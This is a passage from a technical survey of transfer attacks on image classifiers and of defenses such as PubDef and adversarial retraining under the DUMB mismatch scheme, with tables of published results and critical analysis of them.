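Other experiments suggest that the perturbation limit explains much of the disagreement. In Zhang and colleagues' ImageNette results, adversarially training the substitute raised the transfer rate to VGG16 by 3.5 points at 4/255 and by 34.8 points at 16/255. Wang, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Shared Vulnerabilities in Robustness-Optimized Defenses*, ran plain PGD at 16/255 on a robust Swin-B, a vision transformer, and fooled four ordinary classifiers 78.5% of the time on average. PGD on an ordinary ResNet-50 fooled the three other ordinary classifiers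 6.2% of the time, though the two substitutes differ in architecture as well as robustness. At 4/255, examples from a robust ResNet-50 fooled an ordinary ResNet-50 5.6% of the time.

Wang and colleagues argue that a change of 16/255 can damage an image's content enough to confuse many models, whether or not they share a weakness. Requiring a particular wrong label is one way to check this, because general damage rarely produces a chosen label. OPS, the strongest attack in their test on undefended classifiers, succeeded 71.9% of the time at 16/255 when any error counted, but only 11.7% of the time when it had to produce a chosen label. At 4/255, it succeeded 14.3% of the time when any error counted.

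The advantage against robust targets also ranges from 2.5 to 34.9 points across the studies. *Defense That Attacks* again used the largest limit, and its robust targets were trained with the fast Free method. The other two studies mostly attacked robust networks from RobustBench, a public ranking of defended models. The studies therefore still disagree mainly about the size of the effect, although no comparison across them separates the influence of the limit from that of the attack and the choice of networks.

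The previous section's finding that white-box robustness doesn't predict transfer fits this pattern because it concerns differences among robust models. Those differences matter less for transfer than whether the substitute is robust at all. On robust CIFAR-10 targets, the worst, median and best robust substitutes caused average error rates of 19.4%, 21.3% and 20.5%, compared with 14.8% for ordinary substitutes.

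Gradient alignment may explain why some substitutes transfer better than others. Djilani and colleagues measured it on 1,000 ImageNet images and found that the gradients of robust targets align better with those of robust substitutes than with those of ordinary ones, even across very different architectures. They also tested a defense that combines a robust network with an ordinary one. It ranked second on RobustBench but was more vulnerable to seven black-box attacks than plain adversarially trained networks were. They suspect that the ordinary network made it more vulnerable, since the attacks used ordinary substitutes.

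### How the attack changes the ranking

Some attacks alter the substitute before crafting examples on it. LGV continues training the substitute at a high learning rate and uses the series of networks this produces. In *On the Trade-Off Between Transparency and Security in Adversarial Machine Learning*, LGV caused a 95.5% error rate on undefended targets when it started from the most robust CIFAR-10 substitute, compared with 98.4% for ordinary substitutes. For most other attacks, switching from ordinary substitutes to the robust one cut the error rate by more than half. Both this study and Djilani and colleagues suggest that the extra training may remove the substitute's robustness. A defender should therefore evaluate the networks the attack uses rather than the original substitute.

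The substitute also changes the ranking of attacks. Against robust CIFAR-10 targets, OPS was the best of the nine attacks with ordinary substitutes but only fifth with the median robust one, where an attack called VNI-FGSM came first:

| Attack on robust CIFAR-10 targets | Errors with ordinary substitutes | Errors with the median robust substitute |
|---|---|---|
| No attack | 12.3% | 12.3% |
| OPS | 16.9% | 22.4% |
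| VNI-FGSM | 15.7% | 29.5% |
| PGN | 16.0% | 28.3% |
| AutoAttack | 13.9% | 25.1% |

OPS came first in the 2026 benchmark by Wang, Ge and colleagues, but its examples came from an ordinary ResNet-50 with a perturbation limit of 16/255, which restricts what a defender can learn from the result. A ranking of substitutes also depends on the attack, the perturbation limit and the target used to measure it.

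A well-informed attacker would mostly use robust substitutes. *On the Trade-Off Between Transparency and Security in Adversarial Machine Learning* treats the choice as a game in which the attacker picks an attack and a type of substitute, while the defender secretly decides whether to deploy a robust model. At equilibrium on ImageNet, the defender deploys a robust model 88% of the time. The attacker runs VNI-FGSM on a robust substitute 96% of the time and OPS on an ordinary one the other 4%, so a defender who trained only against ordinary substitutes would be preparing for the rarer attack.

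### Weaknesses that defenses share

If robust models align with one another, an attack that breaks one may also break others built in the same way. Wang, Zheng and colleagues tested this with a simple attack on three families of defense, using ε = 4/255. They included only inputs that every system in a comparison handled correctly before the attack.

They first compared which parts of an image each model is sensitive to. For each model, they made a map that marks every pixel value as positive or negative according to the sign of the loss gradient, or as zero if the gradient is very small. The cosine between two models' maps measures how closely their sensitive regions agree. It was near zero for pairs that included an ordinary classifier and consistently positive for pairs of robust classifiers.

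Transfer between robust classifiers followed the same pattern but was low. PGD examples crafted on one of four robust ImageNet classifiers fooled the others 5.8% of the time on average, about the same as OPS (5.9%). Even white-box PGD fooled these classifiers only 14.2% to 42.0% of the time, which limited how often transferred examples could succeed. Examples from a robust Swin-B, for instance, fooled a robust ViT-B 13.6% of the time, about a third of the white-box rate of 42.0%.

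The clearest link to training comes from systems that answer questions about images. Wang and colleagues kept the language model fixed and swapped only the network that encodes the image. All four encoders had the same architecture:

| Encoder used to craft the examples | Success on FARE | Success on TeCoA | Success on SimCLIP |
|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP, ordinary | 0.0% | 0.6% | 0.0% |
| FARE, robust | 13.8% (white-box) | 7.0% | 11.6% |
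| TeCoA, robust | 6.4% | 13.8% (white-box) | 6.2% |
| SimCLIP, robust | 11.8% | 6.0% | 12.8% (white-box) |

Examples from the ordinary encoder almost never transferred. FARE and SimCLIP, which both use unsupervised adversarial fine-tuning, were nearly as vulnerable to each other's examples as to white-box attacks. Transfer to or from TeCoA was about half as strong. Training therefore strongly affects transfer even when the architecture stays the same, which supports Sitawarin and colleagues' choice to group public models by training procedure.

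The most severe results concern purifiers, which try to clean an image before the classifier sees it. Some blur or compress the image, and others add noise and then remove it with a diffusion model, a type of image generator. Wang and colleagues crafted examples through a simple diffusion purifier with three denoising steps, averaging the gradient over several random runs. These examples defeated eight other purifiers 58.0% to 96.2% of the time, averaging 79.5%. Examples crafted with PGD against the classifier alone succeeded 16.5% of the time on average.

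However, every system used the same classifier behind its purifier, and the attacker had full access to that classifier. The experiment therefore shows that attacks can transfer between purifiers when the attacker knows the classifier, which is easier than fooling an unknown one. Even with the shared classifier, examples crafted through a simple averaging filter beat DiffPure, a diffusion purifier, only 7.4% of the time, compared with 63.6% for those crafted through the simple diffusion purifier. Wang and colleagues explain that a weak purifier leaves many sensitive regions open to attack, and a stronger one then removes the changes made there.

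These shared weaknesses make falling transfer rates harder for a defender to interpret. As retraining makes the target more robust, its gradients may become less like those of ordinary substitutes and more like those of robust ones. Examples from ordinary substitutes would then fail more often even if the target remained vulnerable to robust substitutes. The evidence for this shift comes mainly from online adversarial training, and retraining on static examples may change the gradients less. In Zhang and colleagues' tests, examples from an ordinary ResNet-18 fooled an adversarially trained VGG16 22.5% of the time, while those from a ResNet-18 with the same adversarial training succeeded 69.6% of the time. A defender can check for this shift by including robust models among the held-out substitutes and measuring alignment again after each round.

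## Training against a few selected public models

How a substitute was trained strongly affects which targets its examples fool, so a defender can choose substitutes by how they were trained. In PubDef, a method that Sitawarin and colleagues presented at the ICLR machine-learning conference in 2024, the defender picks three or four public models with different kinds of training, crafts adversarial examples on them in advance, and trains the target on those examples. Sitawarin and colleagues also varied the number of substitutes.

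### The assumed attacker

PubDef defends against an attacker who downloads a public model for the target's task, runs a known attack on it and sends the resulting examples to the target. The attacker can use any public model and any known attack, but can't see the target's parameters, train or fine-tune a network, or refine an example by querying the target many times.

Sitawarin, Chang and colleagues (2023) justify each of these exclusions in *Defending Against Transfer Attacks From Public Models*. The owner can keep the parameters secret. Training a substitute requires suitable data and expertise, and may cost more than the attack would earn. Some systems, such as those that check a user's identity, catch an attacker after one failed attempt, and others can limit or monitor queries. In their summary, they acknowledge that this attacker is "weaker" than the usual ones, but argue that such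 attacks are the cheapest, and therefore likely to be the most common, and that no system-level defense can stop them.

The assumption about training is the most debatable. *On the Trade-Off Between Transparency and Security in Adversarial Machine Learning* also focuses on transfer attacks because secrecy and query limits can prevent most other attacks. But it assumes that the target's training data is usually public, which would let an attacker with enough computing power train new substitutes.

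### Selecting one substitute per group

The selection has four steps:

1. Sort the public models into four groups by training: ordinary training, adversarial training with a limit on the change to each coordinate (ℓ∞), adversarial training with a limit on the overall length of the change (ℓ2), and training to withstand image corruptions such as noise and blur.
2. Take the most robust model from each of the three robust groups and any model from the ordinary group.
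3. Measure the defended network's accuracy on adversarial examples from every public model.
4. If another model in a group lowers that accuracy more than the chosen one does, swap them.

This led to one swap each for CIFAR-100 (a similar set of small photographs in 100 categories) and ImageNet, and none for CIFAR-10. RobustBench, the source of the robust models, had ℓ2-trained models only for CIFAR-10, so the other two datasets had three groups and three substitutes.

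Sitawarin and colleagues grouped models by training because it affected the defense more than architecture or data augmentation did. Wang and colleagues later found similar evidence while studying weaknesses that defenses share. At ε = 4/255, PGD examples from an ordinary ResNet-50 fooled a robust ResNet-50 0.4% of the time, while examples from three robust networks with other architectures fooled it 6.8% to 7.4% of the time. *Defense That Attacks* also found that examples from adversarially trained substitutes transferred better, both within and between convolutional networks and transformers, with one minor exception. These comparisons don't cover ℓ2 or corruption-robust training, so they support only part of the grouping.

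The choice of model within each group also affects robustness. On CIFAR-10, the selected substitutes gave 88.6% robust accuracy, compared with an average of 77.3% when one model was picked at random from each group. When the random picks could also miss some groups, the average was 62.9%. On CIFAR-100, the selected substitutes gave 50.8%, and the two random methods gave 44.2% and 44.0%.

Step 3 uses every public model to decide which ones to train on, so the remaining models are not strictly held-out substitutes for testing. The effect on the results is probably small because there is at most one swap per dataset, but a defender who wants an unbiased test should set some models aside before step 1.

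### The training loss

With k substitutes, the target minimizes

$$\min_{\theta}\ \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\left[L(\theta,x,y)+\sum_{i=1}^{k}\pi_i\,L(\theta,x_i^{\text{adv}},y)\right]$$

The first term is the loss on the clean image. In the second, $x_i^{\text{adv}}$ is the version of the image crafted with PGD on substitute i, and $\pi_i$ is that substitute's weight. The weights add up to 1, so adding substitutes doesn't give adversarial examples more influence relative to clean ones. This makes the effect of extra substitutes easier to isolate.

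PGD starts from a random point, so it can produce different examples from the same image and substitute. Sitawarin and colleagues stored four and drew one at random at each training step, to keep the target from overfitting to particular perturbations. Storing one instead of four lowered robust accuracy by only 0.5 points on CIFAR-10 and 0.2 points on ImageNet, while storing eight raised it by 1.2 points on CIFAR-10.

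They also tried several ways of setting the weights. The simplest are to weight all substitutes equally or to pick one at random at each step. The defender can also train only on the substitutes whose examples currently cause the highest loss, or give each substitute a weight proportional to a running average of its loss:

$$\mu_i^{t+1}=(1-\beta)\,\mu_i^{t}+\beta\,L(\theta,x_i^{\text{adv}},y),\qquad \pi_i=\frac{\mu_i}{\sum_j \mu_j}$$

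Here β sets how quickly the average responds to new losses. If the running averages for three substitutes are 1, 1 and 2, their weights are 0.25, 0.25 and 0.5. The table shows the robust accuracy that each method produced:

| Weighting | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| One random substitute per step | 88.6% | 50.8% | 58.6% |
| All substitutes equally | 86.8% | 50.3% | 62.3% |
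| Only the highest-loss substitute | 87.0% | 50.9% | 57.3% |
| The two highest-loss substitutes | 86.1% | 51.9% | 60.6% |
| In proportion to the running loss | 88.4% | 51.1% | 63.0% |

The choice hardly matters on the two small datasets, but on ImageNet it changes robust accuracy by up to 5.7 points. Training only on the highest-loss substitute comes closest to the worst-case objective of ordinary adversarial training, yet it gave the lowest robust accuracy on ImageNet. This may be because each step leaves out the other substitutes.

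### Results against 264 attacks

The test used 24 models for each dataset, 12 ordinarily trained and 12 robust. Sitawarin and colleagues ran 11 attack algorithms on each model, which gives 264 combinations. Besides PGD, the algorithms include attacks that add momentum, transform the image, use a different loss or disrupt a network's internal features. Robust accuracy here means accuracy under the most damaging of the 264 combinations. This assumes an attacker who can find that combination, for example with a ranking method like FiT.

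The targets were a WideResNet-34-10 for the CIFAR datasets and a ResNet-50 for ImageNet. The table compares PubDef with the most robust white-box adversarially trained networks of the same architecture on RobustBench. Each cell gives clean accuracy, then robust accuracy:

| Dataset | Undefended network | Adversarially trained network | PubDef |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 96.3%, 0.0% | 85.3%, 68.8% | 96.1%, 88.6% |
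| CIFAR-100 | 81.5%, 0.0% | 68.8%, 32.8% | 76.2%, 50.8% |
| ImageNet | 80.4%, 0.0% | 63.0%, 36.2% | 78.6%, 63.0% |

On ImageNet, PubDef is as accurate under attack as the adversarially trained network is on clean images. PubDef's clean accuracy is only 1.8 points lower than an undefended network's on ImageNet, and 5.3 points lower on CIFAR-100. The comparison with adversarial training favors PubDef because the adversarially trained network was trained to resist any change within ε, while PubDef had to handle only transferred ones.

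Another way to use public models is to train the target to have gradients unlike theirs. A defense called TRS penalizes similar gradients among the networks in an ensemble. Sitawarin and colleagues adapted it to penalize similarity between the target's gradients and those of fixed public models. On CIFAR-10, this gave 86.1% clean accuracy but only 49.9% robust accuracy. Training on the adversarial examples was far more effective.

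PubDef's targets trained on PGD examples from three or four models, so they had never seen at least 260 of the 264 combinations. Robust accuracy was only slightly lower on the unseen attacks for the small datasets, but the drop was larger on ImageNet:

| Dataset | Worst attack seen in training | Worst attack overall | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 90.3% | 88.6% | 1.7 points |
| CIFAR-100 | 52.6% | 50.8% | 1.8 points |
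| ImageNet | 70.6% | 63.0% | 7.6 points |

The most damaging ImageNet attack combined momentum with several image transformations and used a public ResNet-50, the same architecture as the target. Plain PGD was a stronger attack than average, which may help explain why training on it worked so well. *Deepfake detectors are DUMB*, by contrast, reports further gains from training detectors on several attacks as well as several substitutes.

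The test includes robust substitutes, which many transfer-attack benchmarks omit. *On the Trade-Off Between Transparency and Security in Adversarial Machine Learning* estimates that using only undefended substitutes can understate the loss of accuracy by up to a factor of 3.73.

Two other features of the test make it easier than a real attack could be. All 11 algorithms date from 2022 or earlier, and newer ones such as OPS have proved much stronger against older defenses. The attacker also uses the same source model and algorithm for every image. Mamede and colleagues found that choosing the best combination for each image greatly increased success against deepfake detectors. PubDef's robust accuracy would presumably fall under such an attack too.

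### Four substitutes or twenty-four?

Sitawarin and colleagues trained CIFAR-10 targets on 8, 12 and all 24 public models and compared them with the standard four. They also left out one group at a time and tried single substitutes:

| Substitutes used in training | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| One, ℓ2-robust or corruption-robust | – | over 55% |
| Three, no corruption-robust model | 94.9% | 56.9% |
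| Three, no ℓ2-robust model | 95.0% | 60.1% |
| Three, no ℓ∞-robust model | 95.3% | 80.6% |
| Three, no ordinary model | 95.4% | 83.4% |
| Four, one from each group | 96.1% | 88.6% |
| 8, 12 or 24 | about 1 point lower than with four | about 1 point higher than with four |

Going from 4 to 24 substitutes raises robust accuracy and lowers clean accuracy by about one point each. Each setting has only one trained network, so part of these differences could be chance. The target trained with all 24 models has trained against every substitute in the test, so the extra point of robust accuracy is close to the most the defender could gain by adding substitutes from this pool. The experiment doesn't measure how either target would perform against a new kind of public model.

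By contrast, adding the right fourth substitute raises robustness by up to 31.7 points. Without a corruption-robust model, PubDef is less robust than ordinary white-box adversarial training (56.9% against 68.8%), and leaving out the ℓ2-robust model lowers robustness by 28.5 points. In every case, the most damaging attack came from the missing group. So robustness stops improving once the substitutes cover the kinds of adversarial examples in the test, which may take very few models if the defender chooses them well.

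The gain from adding substitute models can depend heavily on which models are added. Training against an ℓ2-robust substitute alone gives over 55% robust accuracy. Adding an ordinary model and an ℓ∞-robust one raises this only to 56.9%, but adding a corruption-robust model to those three raises it to 88.6%. A defender who stopped at three substitutes because robustness had levelled off would have missed most of the available improvement.

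Leaving out a group also reduces the number of substitutes from four to three, so Sitawarin and colleagues repeated the test with a replacement from each remaining group in turn and reported the best result. The same groups were still the most important, but the losses were smaller, especially for the corruption-robust group. Some of the 31.7 points therefore came from having fewer substitutes or from the particular models chosen.

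They also trained networks on randomly chosen substitutes, drawn from one, two, three or four groups. Robust accuracy rose with the number of substitutes, but by less each time, while clean accuracy stayed about the same. Each extra substitute came from a new group, so the number of substitutes and their variety increased together. Comparing 4 substitutes with 24 is a better test of the effect of number alone, because both sets include all four groups.

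This evidence of saturation comes from CIFAR-10, the only dataset with all four groups. ImageNet may need more substitutes, since the drop on unseen attacks was more than four times as large there. But unfamiliar attack algorithms could also explain that drop, in which case more substitutes attacked with PGD would not help much.

### Why so few may be enough

Sitawarin and colleagues suspect that transferred perturbations have a low-dimensional structure. A CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 coordinates, and a white-box attacker can change it in any direction within ε. The 264 attacks produce only 264 altered versions of each image, so their perturbations span at most 264 dimensions. If those versions also cluster in a small region, training on a few of them is enough to make the target robust across the whole region, including to attacks not used in training.

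They tested this idea by measuring the cosine similarity between perturbations of the same image. It averaged 0.23 within the ℓ∞ group, 0.24 within the ℓ2 group, and 0.17 between the two, but only 0.04 within the ordinary group. This fits the earlier result that training on an ℓ2-robust model alone gives over 80% accuracy against attacks from the ℓ∞ group.

However, the benefit is mostly one-way. Training on an ℓ∞-robust model gives little robustness to attacks from the ℓ2 group. Cosine similarity is the same in both directions, so it can't explain this asymmetry. Sitawarin and colleagues suggest that examples from the ℓ∞ and ordinary groups are in effect subsets of those from the ℓ2 and corruption-robust groups. This can only be roughly true, since leaving out the ℓ∞ or ordinary substitute still lowers robustness by 8.0 or 5.2 points, respectively. They also acknowledge that similarity doesn't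 explain why robustness carries over among ordinary models, whose perturbations have little in common.

Their other evidence comes from principal component analysis (PCA), which finds the directions along which a set of vectors varies most. For three random CIFAR-10 images, about 15 directions captured 90% of the variance among perturbations from the ℓ∞ or ℓ2 group. Each group had only four models and 11 attacks, which gives 44 perturbations per image. These can vary along at most 43 directions, and if they were unrelated and equally large, about 39 would be needed to capture 90% of the variance. The perturbations do cluster, but less than a comparison of 15 directions with the image's 3,072 coordinates would suggest. Part of the clustering may be because different attacks on the same model produce similar changes.

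The structure may also be curved, which PCA would miss because it finds only flat subspaces. *Low Rank Adaptation for Adversarial Perturbation* (2026) used gradients from 9,000 images to find a smaller space in which to search for adversarial examples. An attack restricted to the space found by PCA did about as well as the unmodified attack, while one restricted to a curved space learned by a neural network did clearly better. The experiment compared gradients across many images rather than many attacks on one image, so it supports a low-dimensional structure in general but doesn't confirm this explanation of PubDef's results.

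### What the training costs

Let T be the time for one epoch of white-box adversarial training and N the number of epochs. Sitawarin and colleagues estimate PubDef's training time as

$$16T + 0.2NT$$

The first term is the one-time computation needed to craft the examples. Four substitutes, four versions of each image and ten PGD steps per version make 160 steps per image, compared with ten in an epoch of adversarial training. The second term is the training, which takes little computation because the examples already exist. For 50 epochs, the total is 16T + 10T = 26T, compared with 50T for adversarial training. The two methods take the same amount of computation at 20 epochs. At the 200 epochs used for CIFAR-10, PubDef takes 56T instead of 200T.

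Reusing the examples for several networks saves more computation. Training five networks for 50 epochs each, perhaps to compare settings, takes 16T + 50T = 66T with PubDef and 250T with adversarial training. The formula leaves out the computation needed to test every public model during selection. It also assumes that a gradient takes as much computation on a substitute as on the target, so the actual total is higher if the substitutes are larger networks.

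The figure of 0.2T per epoch applies when the target trains on one random substitute at each step. The best ImageNet results came from using all three substitutes at every step, which requires processing four versions of each image rather than two, or roughly 0.4T per epoch. Attacking three substitutes would take about 12T and training for 50 epochs about 20T, for a total of about 32T, well below 50T.

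By the same formula, crafting the examples with 24 substitutes takes 96T and the whole run takes 106T, about four times the total for the standard method and twice that for adversarial training. The extra substitutes raise robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 by about one point. Storing one version of each image instead of four cuts the 50-epoch total from 26T to 14T and lowers robust accuracy by half a point.

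A defender with several target models could instead train a separate network to clean images before the targets classify them. *MAPE* (2026) trains such a network on adversarial examples from several substitutes and reports that the network protects targets it was not trained with, without retraining. TSAIL's 2017 denoiser worked similarly, but later attacks defeated it.

### White-box and query attacks

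PubDef depends on keeping the target's parameters secret, because PGD with enough steps cuts its accuracy to 0% when the attacker has them. It is also weak against query attacks unless the defender adds another safeguard. Sitawarin and colleagues tested this with Square, an attack that changes patches of an image and uses the target's confidence scores to decide which changes to keep. The safeguard adds random noise to every input, which makes the scores less informative:

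| CIFAR-10 target | Clean accuracy | Accuracy after 1,000 queries |
|---|---|---|
| White-box adversarial training | 85.3% | 67.3% |
| PubDef | 96.1% | 8.8% |
| No adversarial training, with noise | 89.2% | 66.2% |
| White-box adversarial training, with noise | 85.0% | 78.9% |
| PubDef, with noise | 88.9% | 79.8% |

With this noise, PubDef is slightly ahead of adversarial training on both measures. But its clean accuracy falls by 7.2 points, which removes most of its advantage on unaltered images. With half as much noise, clean accuracy is 92.6% and accuracy under attack is 75.6%. PubDef therefore keeps clean accuracy almost intact only if the defender can stop query attacks in some other way.

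Detecting suspicious queries is one option, but such detectors have a poor record. *Stateful Defenses for Machine Learning Models Are Not Yet Secure* (2023) adapted six query attacks to four detectors that look for series of similar inputs, and found all four highly vulnerable. *Enhancing Stateful Detection of Adversarial Attacks with Soft-labels' Temporality* (2026) describes a modified attack that evades one of these detectors, Blacklight, and notes that attackers can use several accounts to get around detectors that track each account.

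### Attackers with more substitutes, or their own

An attacker can craft one example on several public models at once. Sitawarin and colleagues built three ensembles, each with one model from each of the four groups, and ran all 11 attacks on them. PubDef's accuracy was 91.7% under the best of these attacks and 88.6% under the best single-model attack, so combining four models didn't help the attacker.

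Larger ensembles might. Liu, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Laws for Black-box Adversarial Attacks*, used 1 to 64 public models to craft examples that had to produce a chosen wrong label at ε = 8/255. The success rate followed

$$\text{ASR} = a\log k + C$$

where k is the number of substitutes, and a and C depend on the target and the setup. Each doubling from 1 to 64 therefore adds about the same number of percentage points. The pattern also held for defended networks, including one with ensemble adversarial training. By contrast, PubDef's robustness gained almost nothing from going beyond four substitutes, so an attacker may benefit from a much larger collection of models than a defender does.

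Liu and colleagues also found that simple ways of combining many models fail because the models' gradients point in different directions and cancel out. Their attack is designed to align the gradients. PubDef was tested against ensembles that average the models' outputs, which is little evidence of how it would fare against 64 well-combined models. The success rates of such attacks should also be treated with caution, since *TransferBench*, a benchmark of ensemble attacks that also query the target, found that earlier tests of those methods relied on overly optimistic conditions.

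A more basic problem is that the threat model excludes attackers who train private substitutes. Sitawarin and colleagues acknowledge that a well-funded attacker could assemble a training set, label it by hand or with the target's answers, train a substitute on it, and possibly bypass PubDef. *Evaluating the Robustness of a Production Malware Detection System* examines a defense that makes a public model's gradients unlike those of the private one. The defense reduced transfer at first, but the paper similarly concludes that an attacker could probably overcome it by training more models.

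The damage from a private substitute probably depends on how it was trained. Wang and colleagues argue that public models can stand in for private ones from the same family of defenses. If so, a private model trained with a standard recipe may produce examples much like those PubDef already trains on. A copy of PubDef is the greater danger. An attacker who can train networks could build one by applying the published method to public models and data. Its gradients may align with the target's far better than those of any public model. Defenders can test for this by training a second PubDef network from a different random seed and using it as a held-out substitute.

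## Tests where attacker and defender models differ

PubDef's attacker uses public models trained on the same dataset as the target. An attacker who trains a private substitute may not know which data or architecture the defender used, so the substitute can differ from the target in several ways at once. Two recent studies tested adversarial training under these mismatches, one with everyday photographs and one with deepfakes. Retraining usually helped, but it helped less against unfamiliar models and data and sometimes made the target easier to fool.

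### Eight kinds of mismatch

Both studies use a scheme that Alecci, Conti and colleagues (2023) proposed in *Your Attack Is Too DUMB*. The name stands for Dataset soUrces, Model architecture and class Balance, the three things that may differ between the substitute and the target:

| Case | Source of training data | Architecture | Class balance |
|---|---|---|---|
| C1 | Same | Same | Same |
| C2 | Same | Same | Different |
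| C3 | Same | Different | Same |
| C4 | Same | Different | Different |
| C5 | Different | Same | Same |
| C6 | Different | Same | Different |
| C7 | Different | Different | Same |
| C8 | Different | Different | Different |

Alecci and colleagues collected photographs for three tasks: telling bikes from motorbikes, cats from dogs, and men from women. For each task they built one dataset of 10,000 images from Bing searches and another from Google searches, so the attacker and the defender could train on different pictures of the same things. They varied the class balance by discarding images of one class. Their most unbalanced cats-and-dogs training set has 875 cats and 3,500 dogs. They used three convolutional architectures, AlexNet, ResNet18 and VGG11.

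A difference in architecture weakened the attacks most, and many of them almost stopped transferring. Attacks also transferred poorly between networks that separate bikes from motorbikes almost perfectly, but much better between networks that classify men and women, which make more mistakes on clean images. When the target had seen few examples of one class, the attacker could easily disguise images of that class as the common one, but the reverse was very hard.

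Architecture doesn't always matter most, however. Mamede and colleagues estimated the effect of each shared property on transfer between their 60 undefended deepfake detectors while holding the others fixed. The table shows how many percentage points each one added to the attack success rate:

| Property shared by substitute and target | AutoAttack | Attack with random shifts, rotations and rescaling |
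|---|---|---|
| Exact architecture | 22.3 | 13.5 |
| Pretraining | 9.4 | 21.3 |
| Training data | 3.2 | 19.0 |

A defender who keeps the training data secret therefore gains little against AutoAttack but a lot against the transformation-based attack. Pretraining, the general training a network gets before it learns its final task, had the largest effect under the transformation-based attack, but it is not one of the DUMB dimensions.

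### The attack mitigation rate

To measure whether retraining helps, both studies compare the attack success rate (ASR) on a target trained only on clean data with the rate on an adversarially trained version. The attack mitigation rate (AMR) is the relative reduction:

$$\text{AMR} = \frac{\text{ASR}_{\text{before}} - \text{ASR}_{\text{after}}}{\text{ASR}_{\text{before}}}$$

Suppose an attack fools the undefended target on 240 of 300 images and the retrained target on 60. The success rate falls from 80% to 20%, so the mitigation rate is (80 − 20) / 80 = 75%. The mitigation rate is 100% if retraining stops the attack completely, and negative if the attack succeeds more often after retraining.

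If an attack was weak to begin with, a small increase in its success rate can make the mitigation rate very negative. If the attack first fools the target on 6 of 300 images and then on 9, its success rate rises only from 2% to 3%, but the mitigation rate is −50%. If it rises to 15 images, the mitigation rate is −150%. A test set of 300 images is realistic, since Alecci and colleagues used that number.

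### DUMBer: nine ways to retrain

In *DUMB and DUMBer*, Marchiori, Alecci and colleagues (2025) added adversarial training to this scheme. For each of the three tasks, they trained 240 target networks from scratch, one for every combination of two data sources, three architectures, four class balances and ten training strategies. One strategy used only clean images, and the other nine used 80% clean and 20% adversarial images.

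The attacker had 24 undefended substitute models for each task and ran seven attacks on them, including FGSM and PGD. The attacker also used six simple alterations that needed no substitute, such as blurring the image or covering part of it with a black square. Testing every attack against every target took about 130,000 evaluations. To keep results readable, Marchiori and colleagues raised any mitigation rate below −100% to −100%.

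The strategy closest to the retraining loop described earlier trained the target on examples crafted on the other two architectures, which had been trained on the same data with the same class balance. The table compares this strategy with the others. F1 is a measure of accuracy that balances missed cases against false alarms.

| Adversarial 20% of the training set | Average change in clean F1 | Evaluations worse than with no adversarial training |
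|---|---|---|
| FGSM with a gradually rising ε | +0.05% | 14% |
| Examples from the other architectures | −0.08% | 15% |
| PGD | +0.06% | 17% |
| FGSM and PGD together | −4.26% | 18% |
| Gaussian noise | +0.14% | 22% |
| Mixture of simple alterations | +0.03% | 23% |
| Online examples with a rising ε | +0.13% | 23% |
| Salt-and-pepper noise | −0.05% | 26% |
| FGSM | +0.02% | 27% |

The last column is calculated from two published figures. Across all nine strategies, 20.53% of the evaluations had a negative mitigation rate. Marchiori and colleagues report each strategy's share of these failures, and training on other architectures' examples accounts for 8.11% of them. If the evaluations were divided equally among the strategies, the failure rate for this one was 0.0811 × 20.53% × 9, or about 15%.

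Training on substitutes' examples therefore had the second-lowest failure rate and barely reduced clean accuracy. It also did well against strong attacks, although online training did best against them, with a mitigation rate of up to 96.69% on bikes and motorbikes. But when online training failed, its average mitigation rate was −52.56%, the worst of any strategy.

Examples from other architectures lowered clean F1 by only 0.08%, whereas the closest comparison, a mixture of FGSM and PGD examples from the target's own architecture, lowered it by 4.26%. Marchiori and colleagues suggest that the larger drop may come from the complexity of combining several decision boundaries. But examples from other architectures should be at least as complex in this sense, so the explanation seems incomplete.

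### When retraining made the target weaker

A failure rate of one in five sounds alarming, but most failures involved attacks that had done little damage in the first place. Marchiori and colleagues divided attacks into five bands by their success against the undefended target:

| Success before retraining | Share of all failures | Average mitigation rate in those failures |
|---|---|---|
| 0–20% | 72.53% | −43.13% |
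| 20–40% | 19.77% | −21.30% |
| 40–60% | 4.77% | −5.87% |
| 60–80% | 1.50% | −4.93% |
| 80–100% | 1.43% | −2.72% |

A mitigation rate of −43.13% means that an attack success rate of 10% rises to about 14%. In the top band, −2.72% means that a success rate of 90% rises to about 92%. The typical failure therefore raises the attack success rate by a few percentage points at either end of the scale, but mitigation rates were capped at −100%, so they don't show how bad the worst failures were. Weak attacks' share of the failures is partly due to how common they were in the tests.

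The published breakdown by mismatch case gives each case's share of all failures, although Marchiori and colleagues describe the figures as failure rates. Cases C4 and C8 account for 32.00% and 28.70% of the failures and C1 for 1.61%, but the cases differ in size. C4 and C8 each contain a quarter of all substitute-target pairings, while C1 contains only one in 24. Adjusting for size gives failure rates of roughly 8% to 12% in the four cases with matching architectures and 24% to 27% in the other four. Within each group, the data source and class balance make little difference to how often retraining fails.

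That pattern fits the earlier finding that attacks transfer poorly between architectures. Such attacks start with a low success rate, so a few extra errors are enough to make the mitigation rate negative. The data source can still affect how much retraining helps. On the men-and-women task, mitigation rates fell considerably when the attacker and defender had trained on different sources.

Failures were most frequent under the DeepFool and Square attacks, which none of the strategies used in training. Together they produced 46.69% of the failures, while FGSM produced 5.96%. DeepFool's examples lie close to the substitute's decision boundary, and retraining can easily move the target's boundary enough to change the outcome for some of them.

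Some of the DUMBer failures may come from training on few examples with large perturbations. *Why adversarial training can hurt robust accuracy* proves that adversarial training can make a linear classifier less robust when it has few training examples, and that the error under attack grows with the perturbation limit. Experiments on real images showed the same loss of robustness under attacks that concentrate on the information identifying the class. Conditions in DUMBer were somewhat similar. Its FGSM and PGD training examples had an ε of 0.2, or 51/255, over six times the usual 8/255. They came from the validation images, of which the original DUMB experiments had only 1,000 per dataset. Nobody has tested this explanation.

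### Deepfake detectors: more attacks or more substitutes

DUMBer has no training strategy that combines many attacks with many substitutes. *Deepfake detectors are DUMB*, by Serrano and colleagues, adds one. They trained five detectors on FaceForensics++, a set of real and manipulated face videos. They used FGSM, PGD and FPBA attacks with ε = 9/255. FPBA is designed for deepfake detectors and alters an image's pixels and frequency content. As in DUMBer, adversarial training started from scratch and used 80% clean and 20% adversarial images.

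Class balance was the same throughout, so only cases C1, C3, C5 and C7 remain. The change of dataset also differs from DUMBer's. Both the substitute and the target were always trained on FaceForensics++, and only the test images changed, to faces from another collection, Celeb-DF-V2. These cases therefore measure how well the defense works on unfamiliar images, rather than against an attacker whose substitute was trained on different data.

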